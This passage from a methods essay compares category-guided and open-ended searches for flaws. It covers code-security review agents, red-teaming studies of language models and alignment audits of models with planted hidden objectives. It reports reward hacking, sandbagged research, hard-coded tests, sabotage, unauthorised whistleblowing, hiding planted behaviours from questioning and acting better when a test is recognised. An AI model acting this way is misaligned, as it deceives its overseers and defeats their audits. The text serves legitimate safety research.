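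The security company Trail of Bits has tried dividing the work by bug class and by section of code in different versions of a tool for reviewing C and C++. An earlier version, *c-review*, gave each agent a group of related bug classes from a list of 47 to 64. The current version, *C/C++ Security Review*, gives each agent a section of the code and a set of questions to answer about every piece of it. Another agent then goes through any bug classes that could occur in the program but that the others haven't reported on.

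| | What each agent receives | Role of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | One attack type in one area | Divides the work, and grows during the audit |
| Trail of Bits, earlier | A group of bug classes | Divides the work |
| Trail of Bits, current | A section of the code | Final check for neglected classes |
| Anthropic's tests | One file to focus on | None in the prompt |

In its current instructions, Trail of Bits explicitly rejects the idea that one agent per class would find more. It gives no data for this, so the change shows only that experienced builders disagree. The new design does avoid paying for a dozen specialist agents to read the same function, since one agent that reads it closely can report whatever is wrong with it.

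Advice on prompts differs too. In *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, a talk based on Anthropic's work with dozens of organisations, Yan (2026) recommends shorter instructions for stronger models. He would ask a model to look for places where untrusted data crosses a trust boundary, rather than list vulnerability classes. He often halves the length of his prompts when a much better model appears.

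Yan's advice still relies partly on named flaw types. He first has people and models write a description of the threats that matter to the system. In his example, an invented service for looking up orders, the description includes SQL injection and requests without a login, and the agent then finds SQL injection. Yan uses the example to explain the process, not to test it, but it shows how an audit can be guided by a list even when the prompt includes no flaw types, since they may be in a document that the agent reads before it starts.

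## Red-teaming language models by category and by free exploration

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its failures. Suppose the airline from the first example also has a chatbot that promises to refund a customer the full fare on a ticket bought with a voucher. No line of code contains the mistake, but the airline's refund policy makes clear that the promise is wrong. For a general-purpose chatbot, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful.

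Flaws are also harder to count in models than in code, where a single fix can show that several findings share a root cause. The usual fix for a model is more training, which can change many behaviours at once. Researchers therefore tend to use other measures, such as the share of attempts that succeed, the number of categories with at least one success, or how much the successful attempts differ. They also can't calculate recall unless they have planted a flaw themselves, as in some audits for hidden objectives.

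### Who decides what counts as a failure

Judges often disagree about the same output. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic evaluators to 1,040 responses that two older Llama models gave under attack. One of the researchers labelled every response and counted 48 successful attacks. The evaluators disagreed with each other on 39 of them.

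Some of the disagreement arises because the evaluators have their own category lists. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were answers to requests for misinformation. This classifier would rarely count that kind of failure, even if a red-teamer found it through a completely free search. The classifier also flagged many refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. By its count, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Llama-3 as against Llama-2 (7.7% and 3.5%), while the human labels showed little difference (5.0% and 4.2%).

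Most researchers use existing definitions of harm. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none.

When the model is an agent, there is a record of what it did. *X-AgentRed* (2026) counts a scenario as harmful only if two judge models both classify it as having caused material harm, based on the agent's tool calls and the recorded state of its environment. This test is stricter than reading a chatbot's answer, but it still depends on what the judge models count as harm.

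### People who choose their own topics

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's AI assistants to behave badly. The workers saw a few example topics but otherwise chose their own, and the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

Reviewers later gave 1,000 of the attempts up to two topic tags each, from a list of 20. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Less common tags included self-harm, terrorism and child abuse. The workers also tried some things that surprised the researchers, including a small group of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation.

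This distribution partly reflects who did the work and how Anthropic paid them. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts. Most workers earned a fixed amount per set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a sentence template and filling in different words. The results therefore don't show what a large and varied group would find if everyone explored equally and had no reason to hurry.

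The tag "Other" was also common, even though the researchers had compiled the tags partly from the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data, along with published taxonomies and moderation guidelines. Some of the attempts tagged "Other" may have been new kinds of failure, and some may just have been hard to interpret.

The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded. On a five-point scale, agreement among the three reviewers and the person who made the attempt was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

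### Red-teamers with assigned rules

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gives human red-teamers much more specific instructions. A program fills in a template by randomly choosing which safety policy rule they should try to make the model break, how aggressive they should be, and what kind of use they should imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also picks a demographic group to target. The red-teamers still choose the topic. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 dialogues with one model this way.

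Assigning the targets at random made it possible to compare failure rates between groups. Neither race nor gender made a significant difference alone, but some combinations did. For example, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. If people had chosen their own targets, this difference might only have reflected whom they asked about and how hard they tried.

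A written rule didn't obviously make failures easier to judge. Agreement on whether a dialogue broke its assigned rule was 0.47, about the same as among Anthropic's reviewers, who had no definition of harm. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different statistics and material. Members of the targeted group also said that more of the hate speech dialogues broke the rule (50%) than other raters did (41%).

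Weidinger and colleagues compared their dialogues with samples from other sources rather than running a free-exploration group of their own. One sample came from Anthropic and another from a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, both of which had more open-ended instructions. They also included dialogues that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved in an undesired way. Each sample contained between 3,165 and 3,976 dialogues. An algorithm sorted the dialogues from all the samples into 20 clusters by similarity, and reviewers named the clusters. The table combines some of them.

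| Share of dialogues about | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism and gender or race bias | 6% | 3% | 42% | 4% |
| Crime and other malicious acts | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3% | 25% | <1% | 3% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Advice, software and images, or being unable to respond | 1% | 1% | 1% | 49% |

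The instructions clearly led STAR's red-teamers to concentrate on the subjects they had been assigned. But the three red-teaming efforts involved different people and models, so the table can't show how the same people would have explored without the instructions. It also counts all attempts, including failed ones, so it shows where people looked but is only indirect evidence of which flaws they found.

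Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions did not give broader coverage, and that STAR gave more control without more clustering. But their own counts suggest that STAR's dialogues were slightly more clustered. The probability that two random dialogues belong to the same cluster is 14% for STAR, 12% for Anthropic's data and 10% for DEF CON's. STAR's higher figure is hardly a failure, because the researchers chose to focus on hate speech and stereotypes, but it gives no reason to think that assigning categories makes red-teaming broader overall.

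### Automated search that repeats its successes

Free exploration can become much narrower when a program does it. A common method is to train one model to write attacks on another and reward it for each success. This reward does not favor trying new attacks over repeating one that already works.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed three such training runs. The share of first attempts that succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while the differences among attacks on the same request shrank by 37% to 39%. The attacks also grew longer, which affects the measure of difference, and the reduction was about 30% when attacks of similar length were compared. All runs used the same fixed set of harmful requests, so the attacker's methods narrowed, but not the kinds of harm it looked for. No run used a different reward, so the experiment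 can't show how much of the narrowing the reward caused.

*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the kinds of harm can narrow too. It compared methods that start from preset harmful topics with methods that let an attacking model find its own. One model that chose its own topics wrote mostly about hackers, and another wrote mostly about assassins. To measure topic variety, the researchers used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to turn each successful attempt into a list of numbers, then averaged how far each was from its nearest neighbours. The table shows results against GPT-4o, with variety multiplied by 100.

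| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Topic variety |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRAL, with preset topics | 7% | 14 |
| CALM, without preset topics | 83% | 1 |
| CALM, also rewarded for topic variety | 52% | 4 |
| RedTopic, starting from everyday situations | 24% | 14 |
| RedTopic, starting from names of harm categories | 7% | 28 |

Without a list, CALM succeeded far more often but kept finding nearly the same thing. Rewarding it for variety made its findings more varied but somewhat reduced its success. RedTopic, which was designed around that reward, produced findings as varied as those from the method with preset topics, so a search can cover varied ground without a category list. The narrowing seems to come largely from rewarding success alone, so it may not occur in an auditing agent that was not trained this way.

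The last two rows come closest to directly testing the use of a list. Giving RedTopic the names of harm categories doubled its topic variety but cut its success rate by more than two-thirds. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to missing context, since a category name gives the attacker less information than a realistic situation does. If so, a list that paired each category with a situation might have done better.

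Ding and colleagues also multiply success by variety and describe the result as the number of distinct vulnerabilities found in 100 attempts. A few very unusual successes can give the same product as many similar ones, so the result isn't a count. Some of the products reported for the methods with preset topics also don't match their success rates, so the separate figures for success and variety are a better guide. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) likewise recommends reporting coverage beside the success rate, because a high rate can come from repeating a few things that work.

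### Search over a grid

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) had a program search a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. They call the search open-ended, but the categories and styles were fixed in advance, much like those in Cloudflare's grid of attack types and code areas.

Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. At every step, the program takes a stored prompt, chooses a different cell, and has a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell. It sends the new prompt to the target model, and a judge model compares the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The program keeps whichever prompt got the more unsafe response. It more often chooses cells whose prompts are weak, so it keeps returning to categories where it has not yet succeeded. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, about 92% of the stored prompts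 drew unsafe responses.

However, a filled grid may not contain 100 different failures. The program normally discards a rewritten prompt that is too similar to the original. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but similarity among the stored prompts also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a standard measure where identical texts score 1. The search had started to reuse effective prompts across cells. Someone who counted only the successful cells would have seen an improvement.

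The retraining results raise the same doubt. The researchers trained a Llama 2 model to refuse 1,200 of the prompts from their search, then tested it on 300 others from separate searches. The success rate of those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%. Since one round of training stopped nearly all of them, hundreds of successes in different cells may have had only a few causes in total. But a new search against the retrained model still reached a success rate of 39%, so some weaknesses remained.

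The choice of judge also had a large effect. In a separate test, the program searched for ways to elicit 100 specific harmful behaviours. It succeeded for seven of them when judged by one classifier and for 41 when judged by Llama Guard.

### Scoring a search by its own list

Suppose a list has ten categories of harm. A guided search looks for each in turn and finds one failure in every category. A free search finds failures in four of the ten categories, plus five kinds of failure that aren't on the list. The guided search covers 100% of the list and the free search covers only 40%, although they find nearly the same number of kinds of failure in total, ten and nine.

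Most published coverage figures have this problem to some degree. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 47 validated vulnerabilities in an open-weight OpenAI model, compared with 12 for human experts and 23 for the best other automated method, with the same number of queries. It also reports full coverage of six categories. But the method starts with a separate prompt for each category and explicitly requires covering all six, so full coverage mainly shows that it met its own specification. Its detector also scores responses only on those six categories, so a human expert who found a different kind of failure might have got no credit for it. This makes the lead of 47 to 12 hard to interpret as well.

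*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for red-teaming agents, likewise measures coverage on its own scheme of nine risk categories and 12 attack strategies. Its first 500 successes covered all of them, but this can't show whether the scheme leaves anything out.

Rainbow Teaming is circular in its use of Llama Guard. Its risk categories extend that classifier's taxonomy, the classifier's scores help the program choose which cells to work on, and the classifier is one of the two evaluators that measure success. The other evaluator, GPT-4, gave similar success rates, but it judged only whether a response was unsafe, not whether it belonged to the cell's category, so it doesn't independently check coverage. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), stores several prompts per cell but takes its categories from the same taxonomy.

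RedTopic has no list in its instructions, but Ding and colleagues used the same measure of topic variety to reward it and to score it. They tried two other safety classifiers for this measure before choosing Llama Guard. One gave a higher variety score to a set of prompts about economic harm alone than to any of three sets that covered many topics. The ranking of methods could therefore depend on the classifier. The researchers also sorted successful attempts into the harm categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium, and found that RedTopic's were spread more evenly than those of the other methods without preset topics. This supports their conclusion, but Llama Guard's developers trained it on much the same categories, so the check is only partly independent.

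Few studies measure variety without a preset list of harms. *X-AgentRed* measures the share of available tools that an agent used during the tests. This avoids favouring any list, but two different harms can involve the same tool. *HarmProfile* (2026) uses an algorithm to group a model's harmful outputs into topics after collecting them, but it does so within preset categories and is meant to compare models, not ways of searching.

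The clusters in the STAR study are the best independent measure here, because they came from the dialogues rather than from the rules in STAR's instructions. By that measure, the guided effort covered different subjects from the freer ones, but not more of them. But mixing the four samples in other proportions could have produced different clusters.

### Failures that neither approach found

Anthropic's crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to attack its language models but never asked for harmful code, even though the models were trained on code. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned harmful code in the instructions, but chose to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity. The attempts also lacked some kinds of attack that had succeeded in the researchers' own informal testing. The researchers suggest combining free exploration with a taxonomy, which seems sensible, since a single line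 about harmful code would probably have led crowdworkers to ask for some.

A list can also reveal such gaps after a search. *StepSafe* (2026) used red-teaming to add 512 records of unsafe agent behavior to a training dataset. The share of reporting faults grew almost eightfold, and the share of failures to respond properly to incidents more than tripled. But two categories in the taxonomy, environmental harm and faults in the rules the agent was following, remained almost empty. The researchers might not have noticed these gaps without the taxonomy.

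The dialogues flagged by users are evidence of failures that neither approach targeted. Almost half of these dialogues fell into three clusters: advice and recommendations, software and images, and cases where the model couldn't respond. Only about 1% of the red-teaming dialogues fell into these clusters, whether the instructions were open-ended or specific. Red-teamers were trying to provoke harm, while users also flag answers that are merely useless. Some users can also upload documents, which STAR's red-teamers couldn't do. Even so, a model that wrongly refuses or can't complete an ordinary request has failed by most product standards, and such failures got very little attention in all three efforts.

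Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming data and found that the way they thought about risk similarly led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Adding categories of harm to a list would not necessarily help, because the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another.

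User reports are a useful check on both kinds of red-teaming, but they have their own bias because people can report only the failures they notice. Someone who is convinced by a false answer has no reason to report it.

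## Auditing AI models for hidden or unexpected behaviour

An alignment audit is a search for flaws in how a model behaves, such as a tendency to flatter users or sabotage its developer's work. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have such a flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The group that planted the flaw can check the auditors' findings against it, whereas there is no such answer key for an ordinary model.

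Marks and others (2025) described an early auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means doing what earns a high score rather than what people want. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare ways of searching, and no team can repeat the game once it knows the answer.

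### An agent that investigates freely

AI agents can repeat the same auditing game any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three such agents. One is an investigator that works without a list of flaw types. It can talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in the model's internal calculations.

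In a reading-group handout named after Anthropic's report *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Boyer (2025) says the model from the human game had 53 biases, such as always preferring recipes with chocolate. The investigator had to find their common cause. In one run, an interpretability tool led the investigator to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed.

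The investigator agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent pool their findings. This raised the success rate to 42% without using a list of flaw types.

Pooling could have helped even more. Boyer says the pooling agent started with ten reports. If each had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one would be right about 75% of the time. The agent therefore probably often had a correct report and failed to pick it out, much as Porter and Votta's inspection teams dropped real faults when they merged their notes.

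An agent without a list may also write its own as it works. In Anthropic's published summary of one winning run, the investigator began with basic conversation, then catalogued specific behaviours and searched the training data. Between turns 658 and 780, it tested the model across all major fields of knowledge.

These success rates may not carry over to other models, because Anthropic developed the investigator on the same game it used as the test. Winning also depended on using interpretability tools and searching the training data, which an outside auditor would rarely be able to do.

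### The same ten flaws with and without a name

Anthropic also tested its agents on ten models, each given hidden instructions to show one odd behaviour. The agents received different amounts of guidance, so these tests come unusually close to comparing a search for a named flaw with an open-ended search.

The evaluation agent receives a description of the behaviour and builds a test for it. A later tool, Bloom, also starts from a description. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the tool on the same ten behaviours. The breadth-first agent receives "seed instructions", each describing something to try on the model. According to Boyer, it tried 255 seeds twice each, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations. A chat-only version of the investigator was told nothing about the behaviour and had 50 runs per model.

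The table combines Anthropic's figures with details from Boyer and from VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*. Details of the investigator's score come from Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*.

| | Guidance | Result | Behaviours that caused trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation agent | Description of the behaviour | Told the altered model from a normal one in 88% of runs | Self-promotion, hard-coded tests, research sandbagging |
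| Breadth-first agent | 255 seeds | Found 7 of 10 | Much the same ones |
| Investigator, chat only | None | Found 7 of 10 | Hard-coded tests and research sandbagging, among others |
| Bloom | Description of the behaviour | Told 9 of 10 altered models from normal ones | Self-promotion |

A model that hard-codes tests writes a program that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. A model that sandbags research deliberately does the research badly.

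Anthropic's three agents had trouble with largely the same behaviours, whether or not they knew what to look for. They seem to have struggled to provoke the behaviours or recognise them, and knowing a behaviour's name doesn't help much with either. Similarly, Neef and colleagues saw models that knew the right flaw type still judge a vulnerable WordPress plugin to be safe.

Bloom did detect hard-coded tests and research sandbagging from a description, so better test-building or stronger models probably made the difference. The answer key was wrong about self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect.

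The success rates aren't directly comparable. Telling two models apart when the behaviour is known is easier than discovering the behaviour. The breadth-first agent also needed a person to review its transcripts, and it sometimes succeeded by using the target's hidden instructions, which wouldn't exist for a natural flaw.

### Lists that guide the search and lists that score it

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a public tool for this kind of broad search. A researcher gives Petri a list of seeds. For each one, an auditor model plans an approach and holds a long conversation with the target, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the target calls. A judge model then scores every transcript on the same dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

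Petri therefore uses one list, the seeds, to guide the search and another, the dimensions, to score what it finds. Suppose the airline tests its chatbot with a seed about sycophancy. The auditor plays an angry customer who demands a full-fare refund on a discounted ticket. The chatbot gives in and also reveals another passenger's booking. If privacy is one of the judge's dimensions, the airline learns about the leak even though no seed mentioned it. If it isn't, the transcript may get a high score for sycophancy, and the leak may go unnoticed unless somebody reads the whole conversation.

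OpenAI's moderation classifier missed misinformation in the same way. Petri reduces this risk by scoring transcripts on broad dimensions. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, ranked its transcripts by the sum of two scores, one for how concerning they were and one for how bizarre. A judge can call a behaviour bizarre without having a name for it, but a harmful answer that looks ordinary could still score low on both.

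The guiding list isn't entirely limited to specific flaw types either. One of the original 111 seeds, reproduced in hsiangjenli's *Introduction to automated AI security auditing framework petri*, is an instruction to find out what secrets the target is hiding.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the list to 181 seeds, with new subjects such as collusion between agents. It acknowledges that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could provoke each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Two models' scores are comparable if both were tested on the same seeds, but a higher deception score from a different set may mean only that more of those seeds gave the target a reason to lie.

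Bloom searches for a single described behaviour and scores conversations for it. One agent interprets the description, another writes scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour, and a third acts them out with the target model. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports how many score 7 or more. The judge's scores agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts (a rank correlation of 0.86), although the researchers had refined the instructions partly in response to that judge's mistakes.

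The choice of auditor matters even when the auditor is told which behaviour to look for. For one of the ten behaviours, an increasingly enthusiastic tone as a conversation continues, the altered and normal models differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, and by about six when other models did. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover behaviours and Bloom to measure how common they are.

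### Behaviour that no seed named

Petri's best-known finding is that models sometimes report their employer's apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. This isn't clear evidence that Petri can find flaws beyond the list, because Anthropic had already described the behaviour in an earlier model and could have written seeds for it. More surprisingly, in follow-up tests that varied the scenario, some models tried to report a company for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

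The breadth-first agent's audit of Claude Opus 4 found a better candidate, which Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This is a tendency for long conversations to drift into spiritual themes. A list of dangerous behaviours would probably not include it, though a seed that merely encouraged free conversation might have led directly to it.

Some newer methods define what counts as a failure without specifying which questions to test. Abstractive red-teaming, a 2026 method from Anthropic, starts with principles that a model should follow and searches for categories of ordinary questions that make the model break them. With 12 principles and seven models, the failures included sexist names for courses and enthusiastic recommendations of illegal goods. The search found the sexist names without anyone having to think of asking for course names.

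Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that works without even a list of principles. It looks for any consistent difference between two models and is told to assume at first that there is none. Fifty runs from different starting prompts produced nearly 50 findings per pair of models. One finding was that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Another was that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne".

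Comparing against a second model replaces a scoring list, because any difference between the two counts as a finding. When the two models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference, so it wasn't simply inventing them. But the method can't find a flaw that both models share, and many differences, such as an extra line break at the end of an answer, hardly matter.

### Seeded and unseeded audits of the same models

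AuditBench is the closest published comparison of audits with and without seeds. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024. They trained some copies on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess. This gave four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

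An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each target and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. In one condition the agent could only question the target, and in another it could also read 50 transcripts that Petri had produced from 106 of its default seeds. Each condition had 16 runs per model, or 64 per behaviour.

| Runs that identified the behaviour | Own questions only | With Petri's transcripts |
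|---|---|---|
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

The transcripts slightly lowered the overall success rate but greatly changed which behaviours the agent found. Both changes in the lower rows are far larger than chance would normally produce with 64 runs (p < 0.0001 for each in an ordinary test). Few comparisons of AI auditors show this effect of guidance so clearly.

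The evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest. Petri apparently ran only once on each target, so the 64 runs for a behaviour relied on four sets of transcripts, and another run of Petri might have produced more useful ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose these two behaviours as illustrations.

The transcripts made the audits worse by displacing the agents' own search. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the other agents almost never raised. Petri's default seeds concentrate on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with withholding information about animals. Different seeds, or an instruction to explore independently before reading the transcripts, could have changed the results.

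Sometimes the agent misread transcripts that contained the answer. For the model that became ever more enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, perhaps because sycophancy was a more familiar category.

Varied prompts helped more than the seeds did. Three of the tools had another model write many different prompts for the target and return all the answers. These tools raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%, compared with about 35% for simpler versions in which the agent had to write the prompts itself. One of the three has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. When used on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, it produced messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies and found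 the bias in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. Agents rarely found it without the tool, and few people would think to put such a bias on a list of flaws.

AuditBench can't show how any of these methods affect false findings, because it doesn't penalise an agent for getting nine guesses out of ten wrong. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample, and the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they did.

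### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that some tools can pick up directly. In AuditBench, success rates depended heavily on the training method. The best tool, which has the target continue raw text, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved the success rate by more than about two percentage points. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might resemble the planted flaws in either group of models, or neither.

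In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the search by training an add-on that makes a model describe what it learned in fine-tuning. Their method achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. However, they developed it on models with behaviours that researchers had chosen, so it is unclear how well it would report unintended flaws.

The answer key, which lists only the planted flaw, can also be incomplete. Google DeepMind tested its agent on a model trained to assume that every user is female. The agent never found that behaviour, so it would score zero against the answer key. But it reported that the model now wrote shorter answers with less formatting, and gave advice in dangerous situations without mentioning that it was an AI. Several of these differences held up when the researchers checked them. They suspect that such training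 often damages a model in ways its makers didn't plan. Counting only the planted flaw puts open-ended search at a disadvantage, just as counting only known vulnerabilities does in code.

Many models also recognise an audit and may behave better during it. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote seeds to make them more realistic and added a filter for implausible messages from the auditor. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. They also made planted opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some models overlooked them. A low score could therefore mean that the model behaved well, that it recognised the test or that it did not notice the opportunity.

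This problem probably affects some items on a list more than others. Many seeds give the target unusual authority or secret information to provoke the behaviour, and removing those details would change the test. An audit built around such seeds may therefore underestimate the dramatic misconduct it was designed to find. A search through everyday questions would give the target fewer clues that it is being tested.

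## How to tell whether two audits found different flaws

Ordinary software doesn't come with a complete list of its flaws, so researchers who compare audits have to use an incomplete measure: planted flaws, flaws already on record, the pooled findings of all the audits, or a count of confirmed new flaws. Each choice can favour either a category list or an open-ended search.

### Planted flaws

A researcher who plants flaws knows what an audit should find, but also chooses which types to plant, and may well take them from the same catalogues used to write the guided auditor's list. In that case, the guided auditor is told to look for the types that were planted, while the open-ended auditor gets no credit for finding flaws that weren't planted.

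The share of flaws a tool finds can depend on which types of flaw are in the test set. Semgrep found 10 of the 42 known flaws (24%) in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for agent software. Ten of the 42 were in configuration files for which Semgrep had no rules. Twelve involved credentials such as passwords, and Semgrep found one of those. If the two groups don't overlap, Semgrep found 9 of the other 20 flaws (45%).

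The number of flaws planted in each file also affects the comparison. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files with one to nine planted vulnerabilities. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each file had one and 39% when each had nine, because the models tended to stop after finding a few. A separate prompt for each flaw type would make a model start again for every type, so densely planted files probably exaggerate the advantage of a list. Newer models may stop early less often.

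### Flaws already on record

A record of real flaws includes only those that earlier searches found. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) uses 40 code changes that introduced vulnerabilities at one organisation. The organisation learned of them through bug bounties, commissioned attacks on its systems and its own engineers' work, and each of these sources tends to turn up certain types of flaw. If the people searching worked from common lists of flaw types, the record will mostly contain listed types and make a list-guided audit look better than it is.

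The reference set can come from one of the tools being compared. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Snyk's analyser scores 100% because its own findings are the reference set.

Scoring against a list of known flaws can also count real flaws as errors because they aren't on the list. Liu and Böhme confirmed 14 such vulnerabilities by hand. This lowers an open-ended audit's score more than a guided audit's if the open-ended audit finds more unlisted flaws.

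### A pool of everything found

Galea Curmi and Wilde pooled the confirmed findings from 24 combinations of model and software, which gave 265 root causes. The most successful combination found 60% of the pool in two runs. Scoring against a pool counts any confirmed flaw, so it suits open-ended search better than scoring against a fixed answer key. But the pool can't include flaws that every audit missed, so an audit's share of the pool is normally higher than its true recall.

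The pool also depends on how its flaws were found. All 24 combinations used the prompt with a table of vulnerability categories, and simple pattern matching chose which files the models would investigate. The pool is therefore unlikely to include many flaws from files that weren't selected. An open-ended audit of the whole program might find some of those flaws, but it would get credit for them only if the researchers added them to the pool.

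Even when both approaches contribute, the one with more runs fills more of the pool.

### Confirmed new flaws

Counting only new flaws, as Momeu and Sen did in git2, can put a list-guided audit at a disadvantage. Earlier reviewers have probably looked hardest for the well-known types, so more of those flaws may already be known.

Counting only confirmed flaws can skew the comparison, because some types are easier to confirm than others. A standard tool can confirm many memory errors automatically, but only someone who knows an airline's policy can confirm that a refund is too large. A list of easily confirmed types may therefore produce more confirmed flaws without finding more real ones.

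Counting only officially recognized flaws doesn't make the comparison reliable. *SoK* (2024) reviewed 150 papers on fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It found that researchers had requested and received questionable-quality CVEs, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. A count also doesn't show whether the flaws differ, since two audits with ten new flaws each may have found the same ten.

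### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and check how many of the next catch have marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's first use in software inspections to 1992, when Eick and others treated each inspector as a catch and each flaw as an animal.

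For example, auditor A finds 20 flaws and auditor B finds 15, with 10 in common. A has found 10 of B's 15 flaws, or two-thirds. If B's flaws are a fair sample of the whole program, A's 20 flaws should also be two-thirds of the total, which gives an estimate of 30:

total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / flaws in common = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the auditors found 25 flaws, so about five should remain to be found. This estimate assumes that the auditors search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find.

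Eick and colleagues applied the method to 13 reviews of requirements and designs. They didn't know the true number of flaws, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested the method better in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used inspections that Basili and colleagues had run at NASA on documents with 15 to 29 known defects each, and grouped the inspectors into simulated teams of different sizes. The estimates of the number of defects were usually too low. With three inspectors, the best formula's estimate was typically 27% below the true number, while some other formulas occasionally gave estimates that were far too high, in one case 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues advise against using the method with fewer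 than four inspectors, and recommend a formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

The estimates are low partly because some flaws are easier to find than others. Every auditor finds the obvious ones, so the auditors' lists overlap heavily and few flaws seem to be missing. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports that unmet assumptions lead to underestimates.

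### Specialists and shared blind spots

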